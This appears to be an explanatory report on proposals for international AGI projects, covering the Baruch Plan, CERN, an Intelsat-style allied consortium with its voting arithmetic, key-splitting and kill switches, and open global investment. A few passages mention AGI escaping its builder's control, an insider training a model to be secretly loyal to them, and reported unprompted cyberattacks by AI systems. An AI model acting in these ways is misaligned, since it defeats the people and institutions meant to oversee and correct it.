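Supporters of joint projects often speak of a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but the phrase can refer to quite different institutions. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a CERN for AI could provide computing resources for any large AI research project, or it could work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine. Such a laboratory might do excellent research, but it would be one more developer among many, and Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese competitors would keep racing. MAGIC, by contrast, is meant to replace those companies at the frontier.

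MAGIC would also differ from a project run by the United Nations. It would have its own treaty, and its members could choose any voting rule. A UN project might depend on the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. Forethought compared a UN-led project with one led by a coalition of democracies. It judged the UN version more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of racing or conflict. But it thought the UN version was less feasible, more likely to stall in the Security Council, and likely to require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

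The UN could instead supervise AGI development without building AGI itself. In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, Christoph (2024) proposed a treaty body under UN auspices to regulate AGI development. Such regulation can leave several developers in place, so it would not by itself end the competition between them.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to put a decisive technology, nuclear energy, under international control. In March 1946 a State Department committee published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which drew heavily on the ideas of physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed an international authority that would control uranium mining and run every plant able to make material for atomic bombs. Individual countries would keep safer work, such as the medical use of radioactive isotopes.

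Oppenheimer and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, because a country can use much of the same equipment for power stations and bombs. But if the authority alone were allowed to run dangerous plants, an inspector who found one in national hands would know that the country was cheating. MAGIC has the same advantage, because an inspector who discovered an unauthorised training run above the limit would not have to work out what it was for.

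Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented a tougher version to the UN on June 14, 1946. He insisted that punishment for violators be guaranteed, with no country able to veto it, and that the United States give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. In July, while the talks went on, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific.

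At the end of December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The campaign for a *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, which takes the plan as its main inspiration, describes it as nearly successful. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the vote makes it look closer to success than it was. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

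The plan's failure shows how much can depend on who moves first. A joint AI project would face a similar dispute. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it handed over its companies' best models, and China would want some sign that the Americans were giving up their lead before it let the inspectors in. Governments could perhaps take many small steps at the same time, but it isn't clear that this would have worked in 1946, because Stalin already had a secret bomb programme and might have rejected the American plan whatever the order of its steps.

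Two differences make the prospects for AI better. First, only the United States had the bomb in 1946, so the Soviet Union was being asked to give up a technology it had never had, whereas China already has a strong AI industry. Second, if AGI could escape its builder's control, as an atomic bomb could not, each government has a selfish reason for caution that Stalin lacked.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that AI does its harm "downstream", when people put released models to malicious use. An authority for nuclear weapons would mainly have had to control production. An AI authority would also have to decide repeatedly who could use its models, and its members would have strong commercial and military reasons to disagree.

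### CERN

Twelve European states, including France, Britain and West Germany, signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, less than a decade after the Second World War. The organisation began in 1954. By 2021, it had 22 member countries and still worked from a single site, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021).

CERN is good evidence that recent enemies can run a large and expensive laboratory together for decades. But its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so its members have had few secrets to keep from one another. CERN also never had a monopoly, since the United States and the Soviet Union built their own accelerators, and few people saw this as a threat to peace.

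In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) rejects the analogy because of the military difference. Frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset, and the risks of espionage and model theft are very high. He concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable" and prefers one between the United States and its allies.

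The financial case for CERN doesn't apply very well to the superpowers. European countries pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive for each of them alone. Frontier training runs are now too expensive for most countries, which gives medium-sized states a good reason to join a common project. The United States and China can each pay for their own training runs, so they would need some other reason to join.

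ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer precedent in one respect, because its seven members include the United States, China and Russia. They have remained members through years of very bad relations. CERN, by contrast, let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. ITER is also many years behind schedule. A slow AGI project might be good if everyone else had stopped developing AGI, but it would be a poor defence against anyone still working on it.

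### The problem of a secret project

MAGIC removes the race only if each member believes that the others have no project of their own. States have broken promises to give up weapons before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

The caution that makes MAGIC attractive would also increase the reward for cheating. In an open race, a hidden laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would probably fall further behind. If the leader had stopped to wait for a proof of safety, the same laboratory could overtake it. MAGIC could respond by staying well ahead of any plausible cheater, but then it would be racing an opponent that might not exist, and it could no longer stop whenever its researchers were worried.

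Supporters reply that large training runs are hard to hide, because they need huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each item on the international control list for nuclear equipment that also has civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The small number of AI suppliers makes a treaty on AI more plausible than one might expect. This advantage is weaker for chips that companies have already bought, and it will weaken further as China makes more of its own. Whether inspectors could close the remaining gaps matters just as much for agreements that leave each country with its own developers.

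A member could also leave openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a treaty capping training compute require four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The other members could use that time to stay ahead of a newcomer that had just acquired the chips to catch up. Leaving a joint laboratory would do more damage, because the departing country would take home scientists who had worked on the world's most advanced AI.

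### Sharing secrets with a rival

To make up for this, MAGIC would have to be extremely secretive, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that it could be. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and the US military kept it under strict secrecy from 1942 to 1946. But it kept its secrets much better from the American public than from the Soviet Union. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

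A rival's scientists would work inside a joint project, so the rival would not need spies to learn its methods. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate a good deal. China overtook Britain as American researchers' largest foreign partner in 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), and academic cooperation has continued even though the two governments cooperate little. But the researchers intend to publish most of that work. Sharing a new method for making models more capable would be riskier, and so would sharing some safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a technique for getting the same performance from a smaller model, which they want for safety, would produce a far more powerful system if someone applied it to the largest models.

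One proposal is to let every country join the moratorium but admit only carefully vetted people to the most sensitive research. That would work for most members, but it would not satisfy China if the vetting kept out Chinese scientists, because China would then have to trust that the Americans inside were following the rules. If the vetting admitted Chinese scientists, China would learn nearly everything.

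This arguably matters less than it seems, because knowing how to train a powerful model is of little use to a country that cannot secretly assemble the compute. That is the best reply for training methods, but it does not apply to stolen weights, which would run on a small fraction of the hardware that MAGIC had used for training. A ban on large training runs would not stop a country from running them.

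### Whether anyone should have the exemption

Some supporters of the moratorium object to MAGIC. They argue that the limit exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an international laboratory would not know either. If a training run above the limit is too dangerous for OpenAI, it may be too dangerous for a consortium with better security. An exemption also makes the ban harder to defend, because every government can claim that it is responsible enough to deserve one.

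MAGIC's rule that researchers must stop unless they can prove a system safe is meant to address this, but nobody has such a proof for a frontier model. Finke describes one programme for producing these proofs, from Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Researchers would extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and rewrite them as code with a formal proof of its safety. If this can't be done, MAGIC's rule would in principle amount to a permanent ban on building AGI. Members that gave up their own projects in the hope of sharing the results might not tolerate that for long.

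A successful consortium would hold the most powerful system in the world, and Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule for controlling it. Their general answer is that a small group of companies holds this power now, and a consortium would give some say to countries that have none. Gibbons similarly compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

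Members could also build limits into the hardware. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. China and the United States could then each stop the project, which is good protection against misuse. But either could also threaten to stop it to win an unrelated dispute, and a limit on training would not prevent a member from misusing a finished model.

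### How the proposal has changed

Later plans tend to put the ban before the laboratory. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote in 2024, would first block superintelligence for 20 years, then build stable international institutions, and only then work towards transformative AI under human control. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would confine very high-risk AI to an international joint laboratory. Even there, it would prohibit anything that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. Finke treats a global AI project as one possible condition for relaxing a limit that states have already agreed. Putting the ban first answers much of the objection to the exemption, but states would have to keep up the moratorium for years while seeing few results.

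Governments are still far from building AGI together. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Hausenloy and colleagues had imagined a different beginning, in which the United States and a few other countries imposed moratoriums at home and later turned them into a treaty. The United States would then have to stop first and hope that China followed, which both Amodei's critics and his supporters would find it hard to persuade Washington to accept.

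A revision proposed in January 2026 would narrow the monopoly. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill faults earlier proposals, including his own, for neglecting to speed up the kinds of AI that help people manage risk. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and promote others such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Companies would then have less to lose from the project, and countries would have less reason to race. Forethought is unsure whether restricting only some capabilities is technically feasible. Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the chips it uses, but they can't tell from the number of chips whether a model is being trained to forecast elections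 or to do AI research.

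## What would a consortium owned by allied states look like?

The United States might find it easier to share an AGI project with its allies than with China. Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in January 2026, several governments would own the project together. The United States would hold just over half the votes, and its partners would have a veto over a short list of major decisions. MacAskill took the idea from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

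### The satellite precedent

In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network, as Rose Hadshar and MacAskill recount in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

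The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own international network and working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. It had little commercial reason to serve anywhere except the United States and Europe. The government wanted to reach developing countries too, partly to keep them from becoming communist. It came to favour geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

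In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global satellite system together with other countries. The US government had not consulted any of those countries first. It then invited only the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia to negotiate. It kept the talks out of the United Nations because the Soviet Union might stall them there, and because developing countries would probably insist on one vote per country. The partners signed interim agreements creating Intelsat in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

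Votes depended on how much each country would use the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. The United States started with 60.1 per cent. New members could receive at most 17 per cent between them, and according to Forethought this meant that the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (The figures don't quite fit together, because 60.1 per cent reduced by 17 per cent is 49.9. A starting share of nearly 61 per cent would give the right minimum.)

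On fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the United States needed only another 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could no longer block them on their own. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

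Both sides benefited from the arrangement. The United States got a propaganda victory, the type of satellite it wanted, and the consent of countries where the system needed ground stations. Its partners got a return on their investment, free access to the technical information, and contracts for their companies when the bids were competitive. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

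They also secured a promise of new terms later. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the American negotiators tried to make the interim agreements last as long as possible. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and created a procedure for members to set up separate systems. The Soviet Union launched a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, and Intelsat lost more business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001. The Luxembourg company SES has since bought it, according to Advanced Television's *SES predicts end of ‘big’ Geo satellites* (2026).

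Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes take on partners it doesn't need. COMSAT could have paid for a system alone, since investors wanted more than the $200 million of shares it offered. But Intelsat is weaker evidence that such a country will give up control of something vital. The United States cared most about what kind of satellite to build, and it got its way on that before its vote share fell. Armed forces also had separate satellites. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have much less reason to accept a smaller share if its lead in AGI were growing when the interim terms expired.

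### MacAskill's design

Forethought describes its research on this subject as work in progress and doesn't plan to pursue it further. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but gives them so that others have something concrete to criticise.

Nine countries would found the organisation. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan could buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, possibly at a discount in return for providing chip factories.

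Forethought divides the equity, or ownership, as follows:

- The United States holds 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them.
- Countries "in good standing" receive 10 per cent, half of it in equal shares per country and half in proportion to population.
- Other governments, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, as the project needs money for successive training runs.

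A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained a model above a set amount of compute without permission, and has not attacked the members. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, though the organisation could change it. A country in good standing can buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. A country that is not in good standing loses all AI-related trade. Members accept the same training limit at home and get the same benefits, but can also buy the most advanced chips.

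The organisation would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that would put the project 10 to 20 months ahead of where developers would otherwise be. Governments could help by ordering chips years in advance, commissioning power stations and waiving planning rules. On current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. MacAskill thinks governments should start before rising costs make a tenfold increase politically impossible.

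MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He would make that trade because a project with a monopoly and a long lead could slow down once AI systems were able to do safety research themselves. The trade is risky because the larger training runs would speed up AI straight away, while the slowdown would depend on what the owners decided years later, possibly under different governments.

Allies could also take part as suppliers. Belfield proposes a US-led partnership modelled partly on the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led military aircraft programme. A lead contractor runs that programme, with subcontractors from the participating countries. An AI version might link data centres in several countries into one virtual cluster. This arrangement would give allies industrial know-how, but subcontractors don't decide how the customer uses the finished product. MacAskill's plan is meant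 to give allies some of that control through their votes.

### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the AI's "constitution" (the written principles that developers train it to follow), deploying a model, releasing its weights, ruling on whether a country is in good standing, and amending the treaty.

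If all the equity carries votes, the result is as follows:

| Who votes together | Votes out of 100 | Can pass an ordinary decision? | Can pass a major decision? | Can block a major decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States and all eight other founders | 67 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15 | No | No | Yes (any four can) |
| Everyone except the founders | 33 | No | No | No |
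| Everyone except the United States | 48 | No | No | Yes |

The allies can block a major decision that the United States wants, but no coalition can pass a decision that the United States opposes. For example, if American leaders wanted to continue a dangerous line of research, and that research did not count as a major decision, the other eight founders could not outvote them even with the support of every other shareholder.

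The founders hold 67 votes, just over the 66.7 needed for a two-thirds majority. Any founder with more than a third of a vote could therefore block a major decision unless non-founders made up the difference. Non-founders have no veto, but their votes would matter whenever the founders disagreed.

Forethought doesn't specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 per cent. Equal shares would give each just under 1.9 per cent. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get around 0.2 per cent, less than the 1 per cent of investment a country needs for a board seat. But under the six-of-nine rule, New Zealand's agreement would count as much as Japan's.

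The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix would change these results. It leaves out the six-of-nine rule, so a major decision needs only two thirds of the votes. Companies and individuals can own shares but can't vote with them. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the organisation counted only shares that carried votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or about 67.5 per cent. It could then take every major decision alone, and even amend the treaty. Companies would need to buy only 22 of the 23 percentage points to give it this power. The United States could also have this power from the first day if the organisation left unsold shares out of the count.

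The American share of the votes might be even higher. The draft treaty makes influence over decisions a benefit of membership, so the 10 per cent for countries in good standing may carry no votes when non-members hold it. If neither that 10 per cent nor the 23 per cent counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or about 78 per cent.

MacAskill presumably did not intend any of this, and it would be easy to fix. The treaty could restore the founders' rule and require two thirds of all 100 votes, including any that no one was entitled to cast. An allied government would need to insist on both changes, because the veto is most of what it gains by joining.

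A harder problem is what counts as a major decision. The list includes deploying a model, but not starting a training run or using a new model inside the project to do AI research. In an intelligence explosion, the most important work might happen before the project released anything. The treaty also calls for a scaling policy, a set of safety conditions that developers must meet as their models become more capable, which members would need a two-thirds vote to adopt. Allies could use that vote to demand a say over internal research, but they would have to do so at the start.

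Weighted voting has a mixed record elsewhere. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, found that it makes powerful states more willing to join, but exposes weaker ones to exploitation and tends to go with lower compliance. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, did not adopt weighted voting, and the United States did not join. In the International Monetary Fund, only the United States can block the most important decisions by itself, but other members can outvote it on the rest. In MacAskill's organisation, the United States would have both a veto and a permanent majority.

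### Why the United States and its allies might join

The United States is already ahead, so it needs a reason to accept even these limits, and sharing the cost is one. If the founders and other investors paid for a $1 trillion training run in proportion to their shares, and nobody paid for the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing, the United States would pay about $580 billion, the other founders about $170 billion and outside investors about $255 billion. The American government would therefore pay less than if it funded the project alone. But private companies and their investors currently pay for frontier training runs, so American taxpayers would be taking on a new cost.

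A shared project might also recruit better people. Foreign researchers could become reluctant to help build AGI if it would make the United States wholly dominant, and some of the best American researchers might refuse to work for their government alone, particularly under a president they disliked. These Americans might accept strict security more readily if several countries had a say in how their government used the AGI.

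The supply chain matters more, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories currently can't replace, and other founders also supply essential equipment. Membership could give the United States priority for chips during shortages, and suppliers might agree to sell the most advanced chips only to the project. The partners have more to bargain with now than in the 1960s, when the United States depended on them for ground stations and radio frequencies but not for satellite technology.

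Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment from the United States, sell it to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a competitor, an "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. He grants that such threats look far-fetched today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country is about to leave them powerless. The threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

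This leverage may run out before the allies are ready to use it. Stopping the sale of chip-making machines doesn't disable chips that an American company has already installed, and Forethought notes that the United States could stop depending on the allies once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would therefore need to bargain early, when most of their leaders may still think of AI as another important technology, like electricity or the internet, and see no reason to threaten their main protector over it.

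MacAskill similarly distinguishes two situations. If American leaders expect AI to be only as important as electricity, the project will appeal to them mainly because others share the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will accept much greater costs, and other countries will make more extreme threats. He thinks an agreement is more likely in the second situation, but that the first situation is more likely.

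Allies have reason to join because most of them have little chance of building AGI alone, and if the United States builds it without them, they will have almost no say in what happens next. A small group of democracies could form a bloc before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did when they negotiated over Intelsat. A bloc would give them more bargaining power and leave the United States with fewer parties to deal with.

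### Could keys and kill switches restrain the host?

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. To stop the American government from seizing them after AGI arrived, MacAskill proposes encrypting the model weights so that nobody can read them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

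Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, suggests dividing the key using Shamir's secret sharing. The organisation chooses a polynomial of degree five with the key as its constant term and random numbers as its other coefficients. It then gives each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial, and therefore the key. The calculations use a finite set of whole numbers, so that every possible key remains equally likely to anyone with only five points.

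The mathematics is sound and would protect a model in storage, but a chip can't run a model while its weights are encrypted. Once six founders had agreed to use a model, the readable weights would be inside machines on American soil, and soldiers who occupied the building could try to copy them. Some hardware decrypts data only inside the processor, but it would have to withstand an attacker who controlled the building, had plenty of time and might have help from the American company that designed the chips.

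Kill switches have a similar weakness. If a switch works by sending a signal to the data centre, the host can block it by cutting the cable. A better design would require the founders to keep renewing their permission, perhaps every day, and would stop the chips whenever it lapsed. Cutting the cable would then shut the model down. The host could still try to modify the chips, but this would take longer, giving the allies some time to respond.

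The plan also leaves open who could operate a switch. If any founder could do it alone, each of nine governments could halt the project over an unrelated quarrel, and a hacker would need to break into only one of them. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown of its own data centres. Requiring a few founders to agree would be a reasonable compromise, but they would need to act quickly enough to matter in a crisis.

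MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. The researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version to him, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. Suppose the allies owned the half of the project's compute that was outside the United States, and destroyed it after the United States seized the project. If compute were growing fourfold per year, losing half of it would set the project back by about six months. American companies also own a great deal of compute outside the project, which the US government could take over to make up the loss.

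The allied half might offer more protection if the allies kept control of it. If data centres in Britain or Japan were running the same models, the United States could not easily establish a monopoly by seizing the ones on its own territory. But the allies would need to be able to use the weights without American consent, and the divided key exists partly to prevent any country from doing that. The draft treaty would also allow the entire non-American half to be in a single country, which Washington might find easier to pressure than several.

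The AI might refuse to take part. MacAskill wants its constitution to rule out loyalty to any single country or person, and changing that limit would be a major decision. How well the rule works would depend on how reliably training instils it. Somebody inside the project might also train the AI to be secretly loyal to them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that this would be harder to detect in a single project, because fewer independent experts could examine its models.

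These safeguards could not stop an American government determined to take control and backed by its armed forces and the project's engineers. They would still be useful against a less determined one. An administration that wanted to extend its control gradually would have to break a treaty in front of eight allies, and would need many people's help to do it. The safeguards' value therefore depends largely on how freely those people could refuse, and on whether American courts and voters could still punish the attempt.

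### Bureaucracy, security and concentration

An international project could be slow and badly run. If it fell behind competitors who took fewer precautions, it would lose the lead that was meant to make it safe. To avoid this, Forethought proposes giving other countries influence over only a few major decisions and letting the United States run the project from day to day. Forethought thinks this would secure most of the benefits of an international project. It reduces the risk of deadlock by keeping the allies out of most decisions. Giving them influence over more decisions would make them a stronger check on the United States, but it would also slow the project.

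Including more countries also means that more people could leak secrets. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. Intelsat shared its technical information freely among members, but an AGI project could hardly do the same. Even Intelsat had trouble obtaining military technology because of American export rules. In 2025 Forethought suggested that limiting membership to the Five Eyes would ease these problems. The 2026 design adds four countries outside that alliance because their place in the supply chain makes them hard to leave out.

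Combining several projects would leave fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them. Countries that shared in the benefits would have less reason to steal the weights or build their own models. But a single Western project would be an obvious target, and Forethought expects that China would try harder to steal from it and speed up its own work. Forethought could not determine whether theft would become more or less likely overall.

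That 2024 note also argues, tentatively, that the West should not have a single AGI project at all, because it would concentrate too much power. Competing companies have reasons to expose one another's failures and to sell their best models widely, whereas a monopoly would do these things only if its rules required them. The note considers rules such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But it also raises the problem of how to make a very powerful project keep to such rules, and the safeguards in MacAskill's plan only partly solve it.

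MacAskill's tentative support for an international project is partly compatible with this tentative opposition to a single one, because the plan's merits depend on the alternative. If the realistic alternative is an American government monopoly, adding eight allied governments with a veto is an improvement, because a coalition is harder for one leader to turn into a dictatorship. If the alternative is several companies under good regulation, MacAskill's plan would replace competition with a few votes and keys. His main argument for a monopoly is that it could slow down during an intelligence explosion, so the plan is more attractive to people who expect a more sudden explosion.

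He has become less sure of this. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, he writes that he now gives more weight to the intelligence explosion being fairly muted and to ordinary commercial incentives being enough to make AI safe. The self-accelerating research and unprompted cyberattacks that alarmed Amodei in September 2026 are some evidence against both.

### The countries left outside

The nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population, but together they could pass any decision even if everyone else opposed it. MacAskill calls this unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only form of international control that the United States would accept. He also prefers a membership of democracies to a worldwide one on its merits. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be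 a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to take part in an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent.

Countries outside the consortium would receive a share of the equity and a promise to respect their sovereignty. A country of 10 million people would get about 0.03 per cent of the equity, and one with a sixth of the world's population would get nearly 0.9 per cent. If AGI became a large part of the world economy, even these shares could be worth a great deal. But the founders would decide which countries were in good standing, so they could take the benefits away. The promise on sovereignty would also depend on the founders, and would be most reliable if at least four of them were willing to oppose the United States.

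China would have to stop training frontier models in return for a minority share. Even if it bought all 23 per cent for sale, it could not block a major decision without a founder's help. MacAskill does not propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. To Beijing, the offer would look much like Amodei's original carrot and stick. If China declined, it would face a richer opponent attempting even larger training runs, and would have a strong reason to speed up its own AI development.

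Intelsat for AGI is therefore partly an entente with internal checks. Those checks could make American leadership safer for Britain or Japan, and perhaps for Americans, but they give little power to anyone outside the founding group. Individuals elsewhere could buy shares in the project, but without voting rights. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes that private companies build AGI and that investors all over the world own those companies.

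## Can ownership be spread without a treaty led by a superpower?

Bostrom proposed open global investment (OGI) in a working paper published in July 2025 and revised that August. He describes it as basically the status quo, because private companies already lead AGI development and the government can already regulate them. He wants many more people and governments around the world to own shares in those companies, with firmer guarantees that nobody will take their shares away. He holds the proposal tentatively but thinks people should compare it with more radical plans.

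Under other proposals, medium-sized countries would pool their money, chips and researchers to build advanced AI themselves, so that they jointly own a whole project instead of a small part of someone else's.

### How open global investment would work

The plan has five parts:

- The companies that build AGI encourage wide international shareholding.
- Legal and practical protections make it harder for a government to expropriate (seize) them.
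- The companies strengthen their corporate governance, for example with a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight.
- The host government sets a framework for responsible AI development, or forms a partnership with the companies.
- States add whatever international agreements are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. In his one-company example, the United States helps a publicly traded "AGI Corp" gain a big lead by subsidising it, letting it buy up competitors and restricting their access to chips. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit humanity would also hold some.

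Bostrom hopes that wide ownership would change how powerful people behave. Politicians and business leaders who had invested in the company would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure. A rival government that owned shares would gain if the company succeeded, so it might race a little less hard. He concedes that this is not enough at present to make rivals give up their own projects.

### Why it might suit a short timetable

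Bostrom mainly argues that the alternatives would take too long or meet too much resistance. A national project modelled on the Manhattan Project would need enormous public funding and would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. Americans might have little say either, since even Harry Truman, the vice president, did not learn of the original project until he became president. A laboratory modelled on CERN would also need public money, and would struggle to keep secrets with an international staff. A consortium modelled on Intelsat would need a treaty, and many governments might be unable to afford a meaningful stake.

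OGI relies on existing company law and private money, and company leaders would probably prefer it to nationalisation. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, an online guide to the proposal, estimates that OGI would take months to set up, while the other three models would take years. These estimates are partly the guide's own judgement, but it is plausible that OGI would be the fastest.

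However, while a company can sell shares within months, the protections that might reassure a foreign government could take longer, because they may require new laws, treaties and specially equipped data centres. If AGI is close, investors may get the shares before the protections are in place.

Bostrom also argues that OGI would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans alone shared a national project equally, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For worldwide share ownership, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, and the figure for shares measures how the money is distributed, which can be very different from how decision-making power is distributed.

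### A share of profits and a share of control

Suppose a country's citizens own 3 per cent of AGI Corp. The company earns $1 trillion, pays the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent and distributes the rest. The country's investors receive 3 per cent of $790 billion, or $23.7 billion, before any tax on dividends. The US government receives $210 billion in tax without owning any shares. Bostrom accepts that this would give other countries a reason to prefer an Intelsat-style project, where they might escape American taxes.

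The citizens' influence could be much smaller than their share of the profits. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, and in his illustration an ordinary share carries one vote while a founder's share carries 1,000. If 99 of every 100 shares are ordinary and one is a founder's share, every 100 shares carry 1,099 votes. The country's three ordinary shares in every 100 then carry 0.27 per cent of the votes. The founders hold 91 per cent of the votes, although they receive 1 per cent of the dividends.

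Equal voting would not help much, because a country with 3 per cent cannot outvote the other shareholders, and thousands of separate investors may not vote together. Shareholders also elect a board, which appoints managers, and it is usually the managers who decide which products to release. The host government can forbid a release everywhere, whereas the country with 3 per cent can only regulate the product inside its own borders.

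A shareholder can also have control without profit. A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. A foreign government worried about how AGI Corp used its models would get more protection from one golden share than from billions of dollars' worth of ordinary shares. But the founders and the host government would have to agree to grant the golden share, and they have less reason to do that than to accept the foreign government's money.

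### What happens if the host takes over

Ordinary shares would not stop the American government from taking the company over. Bostrom's first reply is that the Fifth Amendment would require due process and just compensation. Foreign shareholders can sue in American courts to enforce this. A treaty offers weaker protection, because Congress can override it within the United States by passing a later law. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946.

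He would add practical obstacles. The company could put data centres and copies of its model weights in several countries, so that seizing its American property would not capture everything. Countries could also share a kill switch, like the one considered for MacAskill's project, that shuts down the data centres unless enough countries keep renewing their permission. If at least four of nine countries had to give permission, six would have to withhold it to stop the data centres, so no country could stop the company alone.

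The US Constitution protects investors' money better than their influence. Bostrom himself describes how the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Similarly, a country that bought shares to gain a say over AGI could win compensation and still lose its say. An intelligence explosion might also be over before even a two-year lawsuit ended.

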